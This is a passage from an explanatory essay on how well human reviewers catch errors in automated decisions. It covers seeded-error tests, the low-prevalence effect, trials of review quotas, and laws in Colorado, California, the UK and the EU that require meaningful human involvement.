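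In the later session, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, so those seven were clearly visible. The two settings differed in other ways, and the ordinary clinic workload may explain part of the gap. But radiologists would probably try harder with patients they believed were real, which makes the result more convincing.

How often each kind of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

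Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors when the machine makes fewer of them. Suppose the machine's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the reviewers' catch rate falls from 70% to 50% as a result. Missed errors still drop from six to one per 1,000 outputs, so the improvement is worthwhile. But an employer who applied the catch rate measured on the old machine to the new one would overestimate how many errors reviewers catch.

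### Whether a test changes what it measures

Seeding errors makes them more common, so it can improve the performance it is supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters on a screen and added trials that always contained one. The students then found more of the rare letters in the ordinary trials.

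In one experiment, the students looked for both T and O. When every extra trial contained the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often. Likewise, an employer who seeds only invented legal citations may train reviewers to spot those, and may learn nothing about how the reviewers handle wrong dates.

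Adding test items can also lower people's threshold for reporting a target without improving their skill. Chen and Howe added enough extra targets that 44% of images contained one. Participants found more of the real targets but probably also raised more false alarms, and there was only weak evidence that they had become better at distinguishing images with targets from those without.

An employer who wants to measure the normal catch rate should therefore seed sparingly, as Evans's team did. Seeding more often and telling reviewers at once what they missed can improve the catch rate, but the employer should expect it to drop if the seeding stops.

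Realistic test items are hard to write from scratch. The machine's past errors are a better source, provided they include some that reviewers originally missed, because a test made up only of errors that somebody caught will be too easy. Evans's team included old mammograms that radiologists had read as normal one or two years before the cancer was found. The employer has to remove every seeded item before it takes effect, so that a test denial never reaches a patient.

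### How many test items an employer needs

Suppose a good reviewer catches 90% of errors and a poor one catches 75%. The table shows how often a test with a reasonable pass mark would fail the good reviewer or pass the poor one.

| Seeded errors | Pass mark | Good reviewer fails | Poor reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 13% | 23% |
| 50 | 42 | 6% | 9% |
| 100 | 83 | 1% | 4% |

Twenty test items are far too few to justify disciplining anyone. Each radiologist in Evans's study saw only about eight, so the researchers analyzed the whole group's results as if they came from a single reader.

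A random audit of ordinary work finds even fewer errors. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a sample of 200 contains about four errors. A reviewer who caught three of them would score 75%, but the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The auditor would have to examine about 5,000 outputs to collect 100 machine errors, or 20,000 if the error rate were 0.5%. If 2% of chatbot conversations contain an error, the manager who reads 40 a week has a 45% chance of seeing none in a given week.

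Employers still need random audits to discover kinds of error that nobody thought to seed. They also need them to estimate the machine's error rate, without which they can't convert a catch rate into a number of missed errors.

### Testing a quota

The best way to find out whether a quota harms the check is to vary the time per item at random and compare catch rates. Rieger and colleagues randomly varied the time limit for novices screening bags, but too few of the bags contained a weapon that the machine had missed. An employer can fix that by deliberately adding such misses to the workload.

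Suppose 12 reviewers have four minutes per item and their employer wants to know whether six minutes would be better. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, start with four minutes and the other half with six, and the groups later swap. Reviewers differ so much that, without the swap, the result could depend on which group had more of the naturally careful ones. Each period should last at least a couple of weeks, and the employer should ignore data from the first few days of each, because people in the alien-medicine experiment kept hurrying after the clocks were removed.

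Both groups need the same proportion of seeded errors, or the prevalence effect will favour one of them. They also need some seeded items that are correct, to show whether extra time makes people better at spotting errors or merely more willing to object. The employer has to add staff to the slower group, or its queue will grow and the reviewers may hurry despite their longer time limit.

The employer needs about 100 seeded errors at each limit to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 75% and 90%. With one seeded error per 100 items and seven hours of reviewing a day, the slower group would take about five weeks to see that many. Detecting a difference between 85% and 90% takes nearly 700 errors at each limit, or about eight months. A small team can therefore use such a trial to rule out a large drop in the catch rate but not a modest one.

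A trial like this needs a stopping rule. The aviation authorities allowed Buser's trial on condition that the researchers checked detection regularly and stopped at once if security was at risk. An employer who tests a tighter quota on medical or financial decisions should accept the same condition.

Suppose six minutes per item instead of four raises the catch rate from 75% to 90%. For 1,000 items with 20 errors, the two extra minutes per item add up to 33 hours, and reviewers catch three more errors. That is 11 hours of work per additional error caught, which would be worthwhile for a missed cancer but not for a misspelt product description. If the catch rate doesn't change, the four-minute limit probably isn't why reviewers miss errors, and the employer could use the same design to test a different remedy, such as having reviewers answer before they see the machine's output.

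## What the law asks of a human check

Few laws require an employer to find out how many errors its reviewers catch. Laws on automated decisions mostly require a person to take part, and many also require that the person be able to disagree with the machine. Of the laws in the table, only Colorado's new rules clearly treat the reviewer's time as relevant.

| Law | What the person must have or do | Reviewer's time |
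|---|---|---|
| Colorado's rules on automated decisions | Review substantial other information, with authority and expertise | Listed as evidence |
| California's SB 947, on discipline and dismissal | Corroborate the output with other information | No minimum reported |
| California's privacy rules | Understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | Not mentioned |
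| UK data protection law | Be meaningfully involved in taking the decision | Not mentioned |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Take enough part that the decision isn't "solely" automated | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Have competence, training, authority and "necessary support" | Not mentioned, though support could include it |

### Colorado counts time as evidence

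Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to technology that "materially influences" an important decision about a person, such as one on a job or a loan. It protects employees and job applicants as well as customers. The state's Attorney General adopted detailed rules in November 2026, which also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). If a tool didn't materially influence a decision, the employer owes the applicant much less, so employers have good reason to argue that a human made the decision.

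Rule 6.2 puts the burden of proof on them. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text for an audience of recruiters. If a system ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person, and the employer looks at the result before or during the decision, the rule presumes that the result mattered. The employer can rebut this with evidence about whoever decided:

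- They independently reviewed substantial information other than the system's output.
- They "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so.
- They had the authority to conduct their own review.
- They had the expertise to conduct it.

The employer can also point to a decision that went against the output. One example in the rules is a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but this manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, whereas a manager who simply hires the top name on the list can't.

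The state seems to have added the words about time in the autumn. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), from August, contained two versions of the test, and neither listed time among the evidence.

"Reasonably necessary" is close to Naito's definition of L, the time an item needs regardless of the schedule. Suppose a system ranks 180 applicants and a recruiter reviews them in three hours, at one minute each. If reading a CV and a work sample takes four minutes, a proper review would have taken 12 hours, and the recruiter's calendar would be poor evidence that one took place. A written target of 60 applicants an hour would be worse for the employer, because it would show that the employer never meant the recruiter to have enough time. The employer could reply that a minute is enough for an applicant who lacks a required licence, and the rule does not exclude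 that argument.

Most employers have little evidence of whether their human checks meet the legal standard. Staney, who has worked in recruiting for 20 years, can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they reached a decision. Employers tracked only how fast recruiters worked.

One of the August versions would also have accepted proof that the person recorded a judgement before seeing the machine's answer, the order of work that reduced overreliance in the alien-medicine experiment. The state preferred the other version, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), though the October draft left room for other evidence from the time of the decision. An employer who keeps a record of that first judgement would probably still benefit from it.

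Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected to the October draft's presumption, which applied when the reviewer's decision matched the tool's output. It would apply even when a trained reviewer independently reached the same answer as an accurate tool, so in Crenshaw's view the rule punishes accuracy and gives employers less reason to have anyone review at all.

If a tool is correct 95% of the time, even an excellent reviewer will agree with it about 95% of the time, so agreement can't show who was careful. That is a good reason to ask for evidence of how the reviewer worked, and to give little weight to an occasional decision against the output, since an employer can collect such decisions even if its reviewers catch few errors.

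The law also excludes tools that people use only to summarise, organise or route information for human review. But a summary that leaves out an applicant's best qualification could easily decide the outcome, and a hurried recruiter is the least likely to open the original application.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Staney reports that enforcement is on hold until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation. The presumption determines only whether the law covers a tool, not whether anybody suffered discrimination.

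### When a rejected applicant asks for a person

A rejected applicant in Colorado can also ask for a human review. According to Staney, the adopted rules require the employer to confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, without help from AI.

Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the human reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who didn't make the original decision and doesn't work under the person who did. Upper management must not steer the result, and the employer must protect the reviewer from retaliation. A target like the one reported at naviHealth, which measured staff by how closely they matched a forecast, would look a lot like steering.

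The draft set no minimum review time and no maximum caseload, but it required the employer to keep timestamps of each review and a written justification for the result. An investigator could use these records to find a reviewer who confirmed 40 refusals in ten minutes.

The employer owes a review only if it is "commercially reasonable". In the draft, this depended partly on the employer's size and capacity, the cost of the review and whether qualified reviewers were available. An employer who hires too few reviewers could therefore cite the shortage as a reason not to review. The draft limited this by requiring the employer to prove its claim with specific evidence, and by presuming that a review is reasonable when someone faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as housing.

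Some reviews could also be very thin. In one of the draft's examples, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer confirms that the system worked as designed and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, but doesn't have to look at the underlying evidence. This is the kind of check Cigna described, in which a doctor confirms that software applied a list correctly. It takes little time because the doctor doesn't check the list itself, and so can't catch an error in it.

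### California requires other evidence before a dismissal

California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, applies from July 2027. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) describes the law's main duties. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If it relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must first corroborate the output with supporting information, such as personnel records, the person's work, colleagues' reviews or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

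Corroboration is a better safeguard than a signature because the reviewer has to check evidence outside the machine. A supervisor who reads the same productivity score hasn't corroborated anything. Corroboration also takes time, although SmarterArticles, which draws on several law firms' analyses, mentions no minimum review time.

Employers can probably spend that much time on each dismissal. Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers for low productivity at a Baltimore warehouse between August 2017 and September 2018. That is about one every working day, so a manager could have spent two hours on each. Automated warnings are presumably much more common, and a manager who has to corroborate 50 a day will be tempted to copy the same sentence into every file.

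SB 947 could also protect people who back up automated systems. If software recommended that a bank dismiss an investigator for closing too few alerts, the bank would have to look at other information before acting on the recommendation. That information might show that she was slow because she read the files.

That protection is limited. An employer can argue that it relied mainly on a manager's opinion and so didn't need corroboration. Workers can't sue, and penalties are at most $500 per violation. SmarterArticles also cites the researcher Ben Wagner's 2019 warning that people can act as a "basic rubber-stamping mechanism", which keeps a decision outside rules written for fully automated ones.

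California's privacy regulator has separate rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day as Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different". California's rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. CCIA, a technology trade association, pointed out this difference to Colorado in *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026). In California, a company therefore avoids these rules if its reviewer meets the standard in the table, and nobody has to show that the reviewer had time to meet it.

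### Meaningful involvement in Britain and the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the person checking the decision must have the authority and competence to change it. A company therefore can't avoid the article just by adding a signature, though a literal reading of "solely" would allow that.

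Courts have also considered how much the human actually decides. CIPL (2024), a privacy think tank, recounts a German case in which a bank refused a loan after receiving a credit score from the rating agency SCHUFA. Although the bank made the lending decision, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same year, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in Uber's removal of certain drivers from its app was little more than symbolic.

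These rulings make it harder to avoid legal obligations by appointing a nominal reviewer, but they depend on how much influence the machine had. A court could treat a ten-second review as evidence that the machine had a lot of influence, though it has no rule under which ten seconds is too short.

Under an Act of 2025, British law now treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has considered employers whose managers and psychologists help design the models that score job applicants. It concluded that this alone isn't enough to count as meaningful involvement, because the design happens long before anyone decides on a particular applicant. The person therefore has to take part when that decision is made. A manager who approves 200 scores in five minutes does take part then, so the regulator would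 have to argue that the involvement wasn't meaningful in order to treat those decisions as solely automated.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to identifying the problem. Article 14 requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to be designed so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign overseers with the qualities listed in the table. But knowing about a bias doesn't give people time to resist it, and the technologists in Indianapolis sped up even though they knew what they were skipping.

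For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify each match separately. This at least doubles the number of human checks, though both people could be in a hurry.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products like medical devices.

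### Pharmacies and a ban on quotas

A law can also regulate the quota directly. Pharmacy software displays an alert when two prescriptions could be dangerous together, and the pharmacist decides whether to call the doctor, warn the patient or dismiss the alert. Many alerts concern minor risks, so pharmacists dismiss a lot of them, usually while a customer is waiting.

In 2016 the Chicago Tribune sent reporters to 255 pharmacies with prescriptions for pairs of drugs that are dangerous together. One pair, a common antibiotic and a cholesterol drug, can cause severe muscle damage. In 52% of the tests, the pharmacy sold both drugs without a warning. This was in effect a seeded test of the industry. Pharmacists told the newspaper about the pressure to work fast.

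The results don't show that quotas caused the misses, however. Chain pharmacies, where head offices set such targets, failed 49% of the tests. Independent pharmacies failed 72%, though there were only about 30 of them. If quotas were the main cause, the independents would probably have done better. But chains may have had better software or stricter procedures, and their failure rates varied widely, from 30% at Walgreens to 63% at CVS.

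California banned quotas in chain pharmacies with SB 362, in force since January 2022. A chain may not measure pharmacists or technicians against a fixed number or formula for tasks such as filling prescriptions, but it may still assess their competence and the quality of their care. The law removes the count that, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, draws effort away from careful work, and keeps measures that might reward that work.

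No published evidence seems to show that the ban led pharmacists to catch more dangerous drug pairs. Nobody has run the Tribune's test in California both before and after the ban. A later state law requires pharmacies to report medication errors to an outside body, but those reports don't cover the period before the ban, and pharmacists can't report an interaction they never noticed.

Another reason to expect a modest effect is that the ban protects slow pharmacists from bad appraisals but doesn't add a second pharmacist or shorten the queue. A pharmacist with 400 prescriptions in a 12-hour shift still has only 1.8 minutes for each.

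### Whether the law should set a number

A legislator who wants to protect human review could instead limit how many items a person may review, as US law does for Pap slides. The best argument for a limit is that an inspector can verify compliance by counting items and hours, and the employer can't excuse a violation by claiming that its reviewers are exceptionally efficient. Under Colorado's rule, by contrast, both sides may need expert witnesses to establish how long a recruiter should spend on a CV.

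A numerical cap also protects careful employers from competitors. An insurer that gives its doctors ten minutes to review each denial has higher costs than one that gives them ten seconds. If both face the same cap, neither can gain an advantage by rushing.

Numeric limits also face serious objections. A single limit is too high for hard items and too low for easy ones, and a law that covers hiring, lending and housing would need hundreds of limits. Somebody has to pay for the extra reviewers, and customers may wait longer. Legislators rarely have good data when they choose a limit, and new technology can soon make it outdated, as happened with Pap slides. Employers may also treat a legal maximum as the normal pace.

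These objections are strongest where the work varies a lot and the law is new, as with hiring in Colorado. They are weaker for insurance denials or drug interactions, where people make millions of similar decisions and a regulator could time careful reviewers before setting a limit.

Where no single review time suits every employer, a law could require each one to state in advance how long a proper review takes, test that figure with seeded errors, and keep records showing that reviewers had the time. California has a roughly similar law for warehouses, which forbids quotas that prevent workers from taking their legal breaks. A law for people who back up automated systems could forbid any quota that leaves less time per item than the employer's tests show a reviewer needs. Employers would have an incentive to run easy tests, so an outside body would have to supply some of the seeded errors.
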